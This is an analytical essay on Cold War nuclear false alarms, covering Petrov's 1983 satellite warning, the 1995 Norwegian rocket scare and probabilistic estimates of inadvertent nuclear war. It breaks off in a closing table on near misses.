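Accounts differ on how much he could have learned from these checks. Chatham House reports that poor weather prevented a visual check, in which case not seeing a missile meant little. It also reports that readings from other Oko satellites matched the first. That is hard to reconcile with the explanation in Forden and colleagues, who describe the satellites as monitoring in turn. A satellite elsewhere in the sky would not have had the sun lined up behind the same clouds.

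Petrov followed his orders and reported the alarm to his superiors, as Hoffman, Podvig and Chatham House all describe. Many retellings say instead that he kept it to himself. NTI's *Russian systems show several missiles inbound from the United States*, for example, says he "decided not to report this to his superiors", and the statement by Forden and colleagues that he "took no action" is easy to read the same way. It took courage to tell his superiors that the computer was wrong, because Oko's designers were particularly proud that a machine did the assessing instead of a person.

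Petrov received no reward, and he believed that the investigators tried to make him a scapegoat. In 2004 he told the *Moscow News* that if he had received a decoration, "someone would have had to take the rap", above all the people who had built the system. A semi-official Russian history does mention a "stern conversation" between the defence minister and the chief designer.

### Evidence and guesses

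Petrov's best-known reason for doubting the warning was the small number of missiles. He had learned in training that an American attack would involve hundreds, and Forden and colleagues sum up his thinking as "nobody starts a war with just five missiles". He also assumed that the Americans would not fire from a single base, and he doubted that they would attack out of the blue. These were sensible guesses about how a war would begin, but nothing he could observe that night supported them, and American planners might have thought differently. Five missiles would have been a strange way to start a war, but the attack could have made sense if they were aimed at Moscow. Blair (2014) argues in *Mad Fiction* that either side could easily have killed the other's leaders or cut them off from their forces, and cites secret American studies in which a small number of Soviet weapons was enough.

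Petrov's distrust of Oko was based on evidence. Of the first 13 satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven worked for more than 100 days, according to Podvig. The satellites also carried self-destruct charges that went off if they lost contact with the ground, and these charges had destroyed 11 of 31 satellites by the time engineers stopped installing them in 1983. This record was a reason to trust every Oko report less, but it could not show whether a particular report was false. Petrov had one clue specific to this warning, which was that the console gave it the highest possible reliability rating, a level the system should not technically have been able to reach in those conditions. Chatham House reports that this started his doubts. Like the anomalies American officers noticed in 1979, the rating pointed to a fault in the system and did not depend on any theory about the enemy's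 intentions.

At first, the lack of radar confirmation gave Petrov almost no reason to doubt the warning. A missile from Montana would take about half an hour to arrive, and Soviet radars could detect it only in roughly the last 15 minutes, after it had risen above their horizon. According to Physics Today, the radars would have picked up real missiles only some minutes after the satellite warning. Even then, an empty radar screen would not have ruled out a small attack. Podvig (2003) explains in *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch* that the original radar network had gaps to the north and north-west. It was meant to detect a massive attack, some part of which was bound to pass in front of a radar, and it could not deal with a small one. The small number of missiles, which made the attack implausible to Petrov, therefore also made the radars a poorer check.

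Petrov later said that he had put the odds that the alarm was real at 50/50, yet he reported it as false rather than doubtful. He overrode the warning on a question of fact, but the evidence alone does not explain why he sounded so sure. If he did think the chances were even, he probably also considered what might happen if he reported a real attack. Or he may have been surer that night than he remembered years later.

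### Podvig's case against the legend

In October 2022, in an essay for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, Podvig argued that Petrov made a good call under stress but did not avert a nuclear war. He sees no reason to doubt Petrov's account and notes that, as far as he knows, Petrov never claimed to have saved the world. The argument has four premises:

- The Soviet Union did not have a launch-on-warning posture.
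- The computer sent the alarm up the chain of command automatically, so Petrov could not have stopped it.
- At least three levels of assessment stood above him: the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff.
- Even if all of them had believed the alarm, no missile would have left its silo until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil.

The claims about posture and explosions are one claim, because a state that always waits for explosions does not launch on warning. Podvig defends both with much the same evidence. The claims about the automatic alarm and the levels above Petrov are independent, and would matter even if the Soviet Union had been ready to launch on a warning.

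### Whether the Soviet Union would have fired before an explosion

Blair holds that the Soviet Union followed the United States in adopting "an accident-prone policy of launch-on-warning". He reasons that neither side could risk waiting out an attack, because a few warheads could have destroyed its means of ordering retaliation. By the end of the Cold War, he argues, doubts about retaliation had become so serious that both sides preferred to strike first in a crisis. This is a good argument about the pressures on Soviet planners, but it is weaker evidence of what they decided, since nearly all the documents and testimony he cites for it are American.

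The account of Dvorkin (2015), a retired Russian general, also supports Blair. He lists launch on warning, first strike and retaliation as the three types of strike that emerged from the Cold War, and says the decision to launch on warning would rest on data from early-warning systems. But he does not separately list launch under attack, which Khromov carefully distinguished from launch on warning. The American analysts Skaggs and Fitzgerald, writing in about 1983, also grouped the two together. They credited the Soviet Union with "a launch-on-warning or launch-under-attack fallback option", behind a preferred surprise attack. The difference is crucial to assessing Petrov's night, but neither source settles which option applied.

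Podvig himself used to think that launch on warning mattered more. His 1994 paper, *The Operational Status of the Russian Space-Based Early Warning System*, called the satellites vital to a launch-on-warning capability that both countries partly relied on for deterrence. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that he edited, describes "the counterstrike or launch-on-warning strike" as the main option in Soviet doctrine. Khromov wrote his corrections by hand in a copy of the Russian edition of that book. The chapter does not independently support Blair, because it takes much of its description of the command system from a book Blair published in 1995.

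Podvig was right to change his mind when Khromov, a well-placed insider, corrected him, but his case therefore depends heavily on Khromov's recollections. It has some other support, since Podvig does not remember finding anything that contradicts Khromov in the papers of the Soviet official Vitaly Kataev. For the rule about explosions, he also cites a 2003 book on nuclear command by Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet officer.

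The gaps in Soviet sensor coverage are another reason to believe Podvig. Oko could not detect launches from submarines, whose missiles might arrive first, and the radars had gaps too. Podvig argues that a country planning to fire on warning would have needed much better coverage. He thinks Western observers inferred a launch-on-warning posture because the Soviet Union had put many of its warheads on vulnerable silo missiles and had built a warning system. However, his own history describes the plan drawn up in 1972 as one for a system that could support launch on warning, so some planners may have wanted an option that the engineers never fully delivered.

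Even if Blair is right about the posture, that does not show that the satellites could have started a war that night. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, the supreme commander could not order a launch until the early-warning system had transmitted a formal "missile attack" signal. The words on Petrov's panel did not amount to that signal. Radars had to detect and track the missiles to confirm an attack, and on 26 September there were no missiles to track. Officers could generate the signal manually if both the supreme commander and the defence minister ordered it, but the chapter describes this as a way to begin a first strike.

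So it is very unlikely that the Soviet Union would have fired on Petrov's alarm alone. The evidence is weaker for the broader claim that its leaders would always have waited for an explosion, since they had the technical means to launch sooner. However, Podvig told a reader that even a General Secretary who wanted to launch at once would have needed the preliminary command first.

### Who else would have caught the error

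The evidence that the alarm went up the chain of command automatically has grown stronger but remains indirect. In 2000, Forden and colleagues called it possible. Petrov recalled the General Staff asking him for information, which suggests that its officers already knew of the alarm. By 2025, Podvig thought the alarm had apparently reached the General Staff's central command post, as others had fairly regularly. The computer classed alarms as a single target, a group of targets or a massive launch, and larger alarms were more likely to go up without anyone's approval. How the computer classed five missiles is uncertain.

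Petrov's superiors had more information than he did, since they could look at the satellite imagery and the early-warning army also ran the radars. They had caught mistakes before. On 13 January 1978, the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran the combat computer in training mode while showing the system to a visiting party official. He had not told his superiors. The data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached every higher command centre, including the General Staff's. The early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In March 1979, the system processed the trajectory of an American missile, used for calibration, as a real one. Neither alarm started the launch procedure.

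In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent about 30 command centres of the Strategic Rocket Forces an order to go on combat alert, and all but one recognised it as a mistake and ignored it. Soviet officers were evidently less ready to obey machines than the legend of Petrov implies, partly because the machines failed so often.

Three weeks before Petrov's alarm, however, several levels of Soviet command had failed to catch a different error. On 1 September a Korean airliner strayed over Soviet territory, and radar operators mistook it for an American reconnaissance plane. Chatham House describes how ground controllers tried to identify the aircraft by its engines, and how nobody was alarmed when the fighter pilot following it reported flashing lights. The pilot received the order to fire, and all 269 people on the airliner died. Shooting down one aircraft is a far smaller decision than launching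 missiles, and it didn't require the country's leaders to agree. But the case shows that adding levels of command helps only if someone at one of them is willing to question what the others believe.

In 2022 Podvig wrote that someone would certainly have recognised Petrov's alarm as false, but in 2025 he wrote only that this was likely, which is the strongest claim the record supports.

### The tension of that autumn

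The strongest reason to worry about how Petrov's superiors might have reacted is the state of US-Soviet relations in 1983. In March, President Reagan had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and announced a space-based missile defence programme. The United States was preparing to deploy Pershing II missiles in Europe. Since 1981 the KGB had been running Operation RYaN, a worldwide search for signs that the Americans were about to strike first, and Andropov, who had started it as head of the KGB, now led the country.

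Moscow's fear of a first strike was real. The Pentagon contractor BDM interviewed former Soviet officials for a study completed in 1995, which found that American analysts had understated this fear, the History News Network reports. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that the fear lasted well into 1984. In September of that year, the head of the KGB was still writing that the agency's most important task was "not to miss the real threat of a nuclear strike".

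Fear of attack makes a false alarm easier to believe, but it does not necessarily make leaders more willing to fire. BDM's study includes a general's recollection of a 1972 exercise in which officers briefed Brezhnev on a simulated American attack that killed 80 million Soviet citizens, then asked him to push a button. He trembled and asked his defence minister whether this was definitely an exercise. Viktor Yesin, who served in the Strategic Rocket Forces during the NATO exercise Able Archer in November 1983, never got close to launching his weapons, according to the National Security Archive's summary of an interview with him. American intelligence concluded in 1989 that it could not rule out a Soviet pre-emptive attack on NATO during a crisis, but such a decision would have come from a reading of the whole political situation rather than from a warning of five missiles launched from Montana.

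Soviet doctrine may also have helped Petrov doubt the warning. According to Podvig, the military firmly believed that a "period of tensions" lasting hours or days would come before any nuclear attack. Relations were hostile in the autumn of 1983, but on the night of 26 September the two sides were not fighting, there was no sudden crisis, and Able Archer was still weeks away. Petrov and the officers above him could still think a surprise attack unlikely, which would have been harder in the middle of a confrontation like the Cuban missile crisis.

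### What his report was worth

If Podvig is right, Petrov's call was useful but did not prevent a war. The alarm reached the higher command posts with a high reliability rating. From his call, they learned that the officer closest to the data thought the computer was wrong. Without it, they would have had to study the images themselves or wait for the radars, and the General Staff might have begun calling the country's leaders.

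Podvig thinks the worst likely result was a preliminary command, which would have readied the forces and given a reserve command post authority to order retaliation if the leaders were killed. Taking that step because of sunlight on clouds would have been dangerous in a year when both sides were watching each other for signs of attack. Podvig thinks it unlikely that matters would have gone so far, but he also wrote in 2022 that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had kept silent or confirmed the attack, and that Petrov did not know either.

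The Soviet practice of waiting also limited the harm a mistake by Petrov could do, and only for that reason could he reasonably report a false alarm when he put the odds at 50/50. If the five missiles had been real, his report would have misled his superiors until radars detected the missiles or the first ones exploded, and the surviving forces could still have retaliated. Under launch on warning, the same mistake could have led to the loss of the Soviet missiles that the posture was meant to save, while wrongly confirming the attack could have started a war.

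## A leader deciding while the rocket flies: the Norwegian launch of January 1995

On the morning of 25 January 1995, the Russian early-warning radar at Olenegorsk, on the Kola peninsula, detected a rocket launched from northern Norway. Unlike the missiles reported in the 1979 and 1983 alarms, this rocket was real and the radar was tracking it correctly, so Russian officers had to work out what it was and where it was going. The next day President Boris Yeltsin announced that he had followed its flight on his nuclear briefcase, which he had never used before. There are good reasons to doubt his account, but if it is true, this was the only one of the three alarms to reach a head of state while there was still a decision to make.

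### The rocket and the lost notice

Norwegian and American scientists had launched a Black Brant XII, a four-stage research rocket, to study the northern lights. It was 21 metres long and weighed about six tons, according to *How Boris saved the Kremlin* (Higgins, 1995), a newspaper report from the following week. The rocket left the island of Andøya at 06:24 GMT, flew towards the North Pole and, according to Podvig, climbed to about 1,500 kilometres. After 23 minutes it came down in the sea off Spitsbergen. That is more than 1,000 kilometres from Russia, according to the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute.

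Norway had launched about 600 research rockets since the 1960s without alarming anyone, but none as large as this one. On 21 December 1994, its Foreign Ministry sent a note to the embassies in Oslo. The note listed three launches between 15 January and 10 February and the areas where rocket stages might fall, but it didn't give exact dates. The ministry didn't ask for a reply, so it could not tell whether the note had reached any radar operators. Higgins adds that Norway posted a notice on the international network for airlines and air-traffic controllers, and that on launch day it broadcast the time and place on shipping frequencies. A Russian scientist was visiting the range that day.

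Nobody has established where the note was lost. Alexander Pikayev, a Russian arms-control specialist, said in a Frontline interview for American television (*alexander pikayev*) that it had disappeared either between the foreign and defence ministries or inside the Defence Ministry. Podvig thinks it most likely that the radar operators, and perhaps their command centre, never received it. He adds that the rocket's size may have contributed, since even an officer who had heard about another launch from Andøya might not have expected a rocket that large.

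The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to notify each other of ballistic missile launches, but Chatham House points out that the agreement did not cover a scientific rocket. They also had dedicated centres for passing such messages quickly. Norway and Russia had nothing similar, and Chatham House reports that they still do not. Norway updated its notification procedures after the incident, according to Podvig, and the two governments declared the affair a misunderstanding. But the note had gone astray on the Russian side, where Norway could not change the procedures, and it is unclear what Russia changed, if anything, about how such notices reach its radar crews.

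### Why one rocket could look like an attack

Petrov had taken the small number of missiles as a sign that his alarm was false. A single missile from the Norwegian Sea was harder to dismiss, because Russian officers had studied an attack that would begin with one. An American submarine would fire a Trident missile whose warhead would explode at high altitude, and the electromagnetic pulse would blind Russian radars before the main attack. The Russian military newspaper *Krasnaya Zvezda*, quoted in Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020), described this as one way the Americans might open a massive strike. The rocket's path appeared to fit such a plan, according to Wright's *Nuclear War and the Science Experiment of January 25, 1995* (2015).

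The launch location was also suspicious. In Frontline's *bruce blair*, Blair explains that Trident submarines sometimes patrolled those waters, and that their accurate missiles could reach Moscow in time to kill the leadership. The rocket's speed and number of stages also resembled a Trident's. When the used stages fell away, the radar would have shown several objects instead of one, which Pikayev says could look like a missile releasing its warheads.

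The most detailed account of the alarm is a *Washington Post* article by David Hoffman, which US senator Pat Roberts had printed in the Congressional Record (*NATO Expansion*, 1998). Hoffman quotes Anatoly Sokolov, the commander of the radar forces, as saying that civilian and nuclear missiles "look practically the same" early in flight. Sokolov said that the rocket could have flown 3,500 kilometres on a different trajectory, and that this was the distance to Moscow. Moscow is in fact less than 2,000 kilometres from Andøya, well within that range.

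Russia could not check the radar against its satellites, as the Americans had done in 1979, because they covered the oceans poorly and might well have missed a launch at sea. General Mikhail Kolesnikov, the chief of the General Staff, said that three tracking stations had followed the rocket. Because the rocket was real, any number of stations would have agreed that it was there.

The rocket's path could show whether it was a threat. By Hoffman's account, the last stage burned out 93 seconds after launch. The rocket then coasted, so a radar that tracked it for long enough could calculate where it would land. Blair believes the path was still quite uncertain in the first minutes, when the pressure to report the rocket was greatest.

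### From the radar to the briefcase

The nuclear briefcase, called the Cheget, is a portable communications terminal. The president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each have one. Soviet engineers produced it in the early 1980s, when the country's leaders feared a sudden attack from Europe or nearby seas. It displays warning data, connects the three men and lets them send permission to fire, but it cannot launch anything itself. Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet officer who wrote on nuclear command, called the common idea of a "nuclear button" erroneous, because military crews must act on the permission before any missile can launch.

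Hoffman's account of how the alert reached the briefcases comes largely from Nikolai Devyanin, their chief designer. Devyanin said that the radar operators feared both a reprimand for a false alarm and the consequences of missing a real attack. They remembered Mathias Rust, the young German who had flown a light aircraft through Soviet air defences in 1987 and landed in Red Square, and this missile could hit the submarine bases on the Kola peninsula within five or six minutes. They therefore reported an unidentified missile with an unknown destination. The general on duty also chose to pass on the alert rather than risk taking the blame for a disaster.

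If Devyanin is right, these officers, unlike Petrov, reported the alarm to their superiors without giving their own judgment of it, which left the decision to people who knew less about radar than they did.

The evidence for the steps of that day varies a good deal:

| When | What happened | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 06:24 GMT | The rocket takes off from Andøya | Documented |
| Soon after | The Olenegorsk radar detects it | Documented |
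| Within minutes | An alert reaches a command centre in Moscow | Reported; how high it went is disputed |
| Within minutes | The three Chegets come on, and Yeltsin confers with the other two holders | Disputed |
| Within minutes | Nuclear forces receive orders to raise their readiness | Disputed |
| During the flight | Officers find that the rocket is heading away from Russia | Reported; estimates run from under one minute to about eight |
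| About 06:47 | The rocket falls into the sea off Spitsbergen | Documented |
| That afternoon | The news agency Interfax reports that Russia has shot the rocket down, then withdraws the story | Documented |
| 26 January | Yeltsin says that he used his briefcase | Documented, as a statement |

Frontline's *a close call* gives the most alarming version of the readiness orders. In its account, submarine commanders went to combat readiness and Russian commanders waited four minutes for an order to launch, until the objects fell into the sea eight minutes after the alarm. It names no source, and the timing is odd. The rocket flew for 23 minutes, so either the alarm sounded about fifteen minutes into the flight or the objects that fell were used stages.

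Blair told the same programme that the forces received some orders to raise their readiness. But nobody sent the mobile missiles out of their garages or loaded warheads onto bombers, as he would have expected if the generals had been convinced that a Trident was heading for Moscow. James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, told Congress in 1996 that the Russians had not gone to a full alert but had shown "a greater degree of strategic inquisitiveness". Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet and Russian diplomat, wrote in 1997 that the alert reportedly never reached the launch teams at missile bases. He and Blair could both be right if the orders stopped at a higher headquarters.

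### Whether Yeltsin used it that day

Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called the incident "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age" in his book *War Scare* (1999). He reasoned that no leader of a nuclear power had before opened a nuclear briefcase in response to what seemed a real threat, with the ability to order a launch at once. His claim therefore depends on Yeltsin having opened the briefcase while the rocket was in flight.

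The main evidence that Yeltsin did so is his own word. On a trip to Lipetsk, he told reporters that he had linked up instantly with the defence minister and the generals and had "tracked the path of this rocket from beginning to end". He also boasted that within a minute the military had known the rocket's speed, its path and where it would land. These claims are hard to reconcile, because if officers knew that quickly that the rocket would land near Spitsbergen, they had little reason to alert the president. He also could not have watched the flight live from the beginning, since any alert had to come after the radar detected the rocket.

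Podvig thinks Yeltsin probably did not use the Cheget briefcase on 25 January. No disinterested and knowledgeable source has confirmed to researchers that the terminals came on. Podvig cites a 2014 message from Blair as some evidence that officers demonstrated the briefcase to Yeltsin the next day, although Blair had earlier told Frontline that the emergency conference took place. A demonstration might also explain how Yeltsin saw the whole flight, since officers could have replayed it for him.

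The theory of a staged scene is plausible, but a private message is weak evidence for it. Podvig has moved towards it. Ten years after the launch, in PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch*, he wrote that the alarm seemed to have gone all the way up the chain of command. In 2020 he told Russia Matters that it had probably reached the early-warning army's command centre but was highly unlikely to have reached Yeltsin, and he rated the danger at "3 out of 10". Sokov and Pikayev both accept that the briefcase came on, though neither explains how he knows. Sokov thinks the system activated it automatically and then stood down within minutes. Pikayev says that Yeltsin opened it and looked but gave no order that would have enabled a launch.

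Whichever version is right, Pry's judgment looks too strong. At that point the three men could at most have issued the preliminary command, which is not an order to fire, and Podvig knows of no account in which they did. Whether Moscow would then have fired before any explosion is part of the wider dispute about its posture.

### Reasons to exaggerate

In January 1995 the Russian army was doing badly in Chechnya. Yeltsin complained in Lipetsk that the media kept saying "weak army, weak army", and cited the tracking of the rocket as proof that they were wrong. Kolesnikov hoped that foreign observers of the Chechen campaign would draw the same conclusion. The newspaper *Kommersant* wrote on 27 January that Moscow needed a propaganda counter-offensive and that the rocket was useful for this. According to Higgins, some Western military observers in Moscow suspected that Yeltsin had made up the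 briefcase story.

Officials made other errors that flattered the military. They described the rocket as small, stealthy and hard to detect, though it was one of the largest ever launched from Andøya and carried many transmitters. Interfax, citing a military source, reported that the rocket had been successfully intercepted, but Podvig notes that Russia had no missile defences in the region.

The warning forces had their own motive. In 1997 the newspaper *Izvestia* reported that a proposal to put them under the Strategic Missile Forces had been under discussion in January 1995. The alarm gave their commanders a chance to show Yeltsin how much he needed them and to delay the change, which went ahead a few years later.

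People outside the Kremlin also had reasons to tell the story. Roberts told it to the Senate while urging caution about NATO expansion, and Blair told it as a warning against keeping missiles ready for quick launch. Russian officials who later played it down were defending the safety of their own system. These motives don't establish what happened, because a government that really had been frightened would have had the same reasons to boast of its vigilance as one that had not.

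### What a president could add

If Yeltsin did have the briefcase open while the rocket was in the air, he and the two men advising him were all looking at the same data from the warning system. Their deadline also depended on how the system classified the rocket. Blair says that Russian procedures allowed ten minutes to detect an attack, assess it and decide on retaliation. Such haste makes sense if the object is a Trident. The time limit therefore assumed that it might be one, and Yeltsin would have had to decide within that limit whether it was.

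He could not test the radar himself, but he could ask questions, wait or get information from outside the system. Neither Hoffman nor Frontline mentions anyone in Moscow calling Norway during the flight. Later that day a Norwegian bank called the rocket range. The dollar had jumped because of the Interfax story, and the bank wanted to know whether the range was responsible.

Yeltsin's knowledge of relations with the United States did not depend on the warning system. A year earlier he and President Clinton had agreed to stop aiming their missiles at each other, and the two countries were not in a crisis. *Lessons from Andøya* (Trainor, 2016), an undergraduate thesis, argues that Yeltsin trusted his relationship with Clinton and acted on instinct. If so, he overrode fact on the basis of a guess about American intentions, which resembles part of Petrov's reasoning. Joseph Cirincione, an American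 nuclear policy analyst, writes in a 2013 book that he believes senior officers told Yeltsin he had to launch, and that Yeltsin concluded his radars were in error. The radars were not in error, and other accounts do not support the claim about the officers' advice. *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022), from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, reports only that Yeltsin "allegedly" doubted the threat.

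The evidence better supports a plainer account, in which the warning system corrected itself. An officer quoted by *Izvestia* said that the rocket was heading for Spitsbergen and that the situation "required no extraordinary actions on our part". According to a 2018 account in *Nezavisimaya Gazeta*, Yeltsin did not hurry, and the military soon reported that the missile was not approaching Russia and so could not blind its radars. Waiting under a ten-minute deadline may have taken some nerve, but Yeltsin did not override the warning or his advisers by doing so. EUCOM, the US military command for Europe, notes that reports "differ greatly" on whether he came close to authorising an attack. If Podvig is right, Yeltsin had no part in the decision, and the officers tracking the rocket ended the alarm.

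Waiting also worked because the rocket's path became clear in time. Blair estimated that the confusion may have lasted eight of the ten minutes. Dvorkin, the Russian general, told Hoffman that a decision to launch might be "impossible for civilized leaders" even on warning of a massive attack. If so, the safeguard would be closer to a leader's refusal to fire than to doubt about the facts. Pikayev was less confident. He thought a single missile would not have led to a launch, but five on different paths towards Russia could have led to a mistake.

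Blair thought the political calm had made the incident far less dangerous than it could have been during a crisis. A president would then have the same screen, advisers and few minutes to decide, but what he knew about the other side would make an attack easier to believe.

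## What the three alarms show about the worth of human judgment

In 1979, 1983 and 1995, the people who examined the warning reached the right answer. Their success is weaker evidence of good judgment than it seems, because missile warnings are nearly always false, and an officer who dismissed every warning unexamined would also have been right all three times. The value of their judgment depends on how likely a real attack was at the time and on what else would have had to fail before anyone fired.

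### Thousands of alarms and no attack

The fullest public count comes from Hart and Goldwater and covers the United States from January 1979 to June 1980:

| Type of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display conferences, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display conferences on possible threats to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment conferences | 2 | 2 |
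| Missile attack conferences | 0 | 0 |

The routine conferences happened either because the sensors had picked up something real that was not a threatening launch or because operators had changed how the sensors were set up. Equipment faults did not cause these conferences and occurred in addition to them. NORAD kept no record of such faults before June 1980, but its spokesmen thought a computer or communications device might send out false information two or three times a year.

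Duty officers were therefore assessing a possible threat about twice a week. For every 37 of these assessments there was one threat assessment conference.

These were unusually bad years. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, use American figures for 1977 to 1983, which show two threat assessment conferences in each of three years and none in the other four. They add that NORAD has chosen not to release its false alarm rates since the mid-1980s, so outsiders cannot tell whether the rate has fallen.

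### The chance that a serious alarm is real

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, shows how much an alarm should change someone's belief that an attack is under way. For rare events, this means comparing how often real attacks set off the alarm with how often other things do.

The figures that follow are assumptions to show how the reasoning works, since nobody knows the true ones. Suppose that a warning system produces 2.5 serious false alarms a year, roughly the American rate in 1979 and 1980. Suppose also that the chance of a real attack is 0.1% a year and that the system would detect 95% of real attacks. The probability that a given alarm is real is then

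(0.001 × 0.95) ÷ (0.001 × 0.95 + 2.5) ≈ 0.0004

or about 0.04%. Only one serious alarm in roughly 2,600 would be real.

Now suppose that a second sensor also reports an attack. It too detects 95% of real attacks, and it wrongly confirms 1% of false alarms. Requiring both sensors to agree reduces false alarms from 2.5 a year to 0.025 and removes few real ones. The probability that the attack is real still rises to only about 3.5%, because real attacks are so rare.

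In a crisis, an alarm from the same sensors is much more likely to be real. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the enemy will attack this week. The system still produces about 0.05 false alarms a week, so a report from one sensor has about a 50% chance of being real. If the second sensor confirms it, the chance is 99%.

| | Chance of attack | Alarm is real, one sensor | Alarm is real, both sensors |
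|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary times | 0.1% in a year | 0.04% | 3.5% |
| Crisis | 5% in a week | 50% | 99% |

The two rows differ only in the prior, the probability of an attack before the alarm sounded. Satellites and radars cannot measure this probability, so people have to estimate it from what they know about the other side's aims, the state of relations and the events of the past few days. Five percent is not an extreme figure for a crisis. Stigler (2016) recalls in *The Danger of False Peril* that President Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at "between one in three and even", though Kennedy meant war by any route, not only a surprise attack.

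Petrov was supplying a prior when he doubted that the Americans would attack out of the blue, and so was anyone in Moscow in 1995 who considered that relations with Washington were good. Petrov's point about the five missiles concerned what a real attack would look like, which is also evidence, but about the particular alarm.

In all three cases, the context made people sceptical of the alarm because there was no acute crisis. During a confrontation, the same sound reasoning would lead the same officer to take the alarm seriously, so human judgment does not always make a launch less likely.

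Whether to launch depends on the consequences as well as the probability that the attack is real. Even at a 99% probability, launching makes sense only if 99 times the gain from launching during a real attack outweighs the harm of starting a nuclear war by mistake. The gain is mainly the missiles saved from destruction in their silos, and it may be small for a country whose submarines could retaliate the next day. In ordinary times, with both sensors reporting an attack, the gain would have to be about 28 times the harm to justify launching.

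### Errors that both sensors share

The calculation assumes that the two sensors make mistakes independently. If one false alarm in ten instead has a cause that affects both reports, the chance that a doubly confirmed alarm is false in the crisis week rises from about 1% to about 10%. A third sensor with the same weakness would not help much.

Shared causes are common in the record. Two of the four serious American alarms began in NORAD's own equipment, which processed or sent out data from several kinds of sensor. An officer who saw only NORAD's display might have thought that satellites and radars agreed when a single computer was producing the whole display. The direct lines from the sensors to SAC and the Pentagon guarded against this mistake.

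A second sensor fails as a check for a different reason when the rocket is real, like the one launched from Norway in 1995. Every working sensor in range should detect the rocket, and the mistake lies in how people interpret it.

The prior can be wrong too. If the true chance of attack in ordinary times is 1% a year instead of 0.1%, an alarm that both sensors report has a 27% chance of being real. Intelligence agencies can also inflate the prior. Chatham House describes how reports from the KGB's Operation RYaN were often exaggerated and increased demand for more of them. An officer who had read such reports would have found a false alarm easier to believe.

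NORAD apparently built the political situation into its rules. According to Bruce Blair, quoted in Barrett and colleagues' *Appendix and Supplement* (2013), NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, and positive signs from any two justified a high-confidence assessment of an attack. In a crisis, intelligence would already have supplied one of those signs, so a single sensor's error could have supplied the second. On the assumed figures, the resulting "high confidence" assessment would have been about as likely to be wrong as right.

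Blair also reports that NORAD worried about sabotage and so, in a nuclear crisis, would have treated an unexplained sensor failure, such as a broken radar, as a positive sign of attack. In November 1979, when there was no crisis, the same failure would merely have been unhelpful.

### Estimates of inadvertent war

Barrett explains in *False Alarms, True Dangers?* that an inadvertent nuclear war begins when a country mistakes an event such as an exercise or a malfunction for a nuclear attack or a provocation. Estimates of its likelihood vary enormously. According to *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk*, assessments of the likelihood of any nuclear war rest largely on intuition and range from zero to certainty. Hellman argues in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that with so wide a range, even an estimate to the nearest factor of ten might improve the debate.

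Barrett, Baum and Hostetler made the most detailed estimate of the risk from false alarms between the United States and Russia. They drew a fault tree, a diagram that traces a disaster back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. They multiplied the rate of alarms by the chance that an alarm reaches the leaders and the chance that the leaders launch. Their average estimate is a 2% chance each year that one side launches on a false alarm. The median is 0.9%, and the 90% range runs from 0.02% to 7%. If leaders would believe an alarm only during a crisis, the average falls to 1% and the median to 0.3%.

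These results depend on several assumptions:

- Russia's warning system and procedures work much like the American ones.
- False alarms are about as frequent as they were between 1977 and 1983.
- A crisis between the two countries most likely happens about once in 50 years, and lasts 13 to 30 days.
- Both countries are prepared to launch before any warhead lands, and in a crisis they will act on one kind of sensor.

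The weakest input is the chance that leaders would launch once a false alarm reached them. Barrett and colleagues began by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updated on the cases they had, which were one for calm periods, the Norwegian rocket, and none for crises. That gives an average chance of launch of one in three in calm times and one in two in a crisis. These figures mostly reflect how little is known about leaders. If Podvig is right that the 1995 alert probably never reached Yeltsin, there are no cases, and the formula would perversely raise the figure for calm times to one in two.

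The crisis figures look too high. The two countries are assumed to spend less than 0.2% of the time in crisis, yet that time accounts for half the average risk. Together, the averages imply roughly four mistaken launches for every ten crises. The Cuban missile crisis, which is the basis for the most likely estimate of how often crises occur, produced no mistaken launch.

The assumption about Russia affects the estimate just as much. In the model, taking one country's forces off alert half the time cuts the risk by about a quarter. If Russia waits for explosions before it fires, as Khromov said the Soviet Union did, the estimate falls by about half.

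The historical record does little to correct these estimates. Barrett and colleagues calculate that 37 years without an inadvertent war would justify rejecting an estimate above 8% a year, but not one below it. Even with a 2% risk each year, the chance of avoiding such a war for 37 years is almost half. Hellman's rough estimate of 1% a year for nuclear war from all causes is close to Barrett and colleagues' median, but it is weak support because it covers much more than false alarms.

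Barrett and colleagues advise readers to give more weight to the ranges and trends in their model than to particular values, and the model is most helpful for showing how much time matters. They assume that officers take about three and a half minutes on average to resolve a possible threat, and much longer in some cases. In a crisis, officers would most likely have about 20 minutes to assess an apparent ICBM attack on the United States, and they would fail to resolve only 0.3% of false alarms before time ran out. For an apparent attack from a nearby submarine, they would most likely have just over three minutes and would fail to resolve about 40%.

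If each country credibly moved its missile submarines far from the other's coast, the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year, even if the officers' competence and judgment stayed the same.

### How near the misses were

Writers use "near miss" loosely. *Too Close for Comfort*, a 2014 Chatham House report by Lewis, Williams and colleagues, counts all three alarms among 13 cases between 1962 and 2002 in which someone contemplated using nuclear weapons and nearly did. But there is no good evidence that anyone in the November 1979 conferences contemplated a launch, and it is uncertain whether any Soviet leader even heard of Petrov's alarm that night.

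A clearer measure is how many more safeguards would have had to fail before a launch. This measure follows from a common model of accidents, described by Chatham House, that compares safeguards to slices with holes in them. An accident happens only when the holes in every slice line up. An event is a near miss if only one or two slices were left to prevent an accident.

| Alarm | What had already failed | What else had to fail before a launch | Further failures |
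|---|---|---|---|
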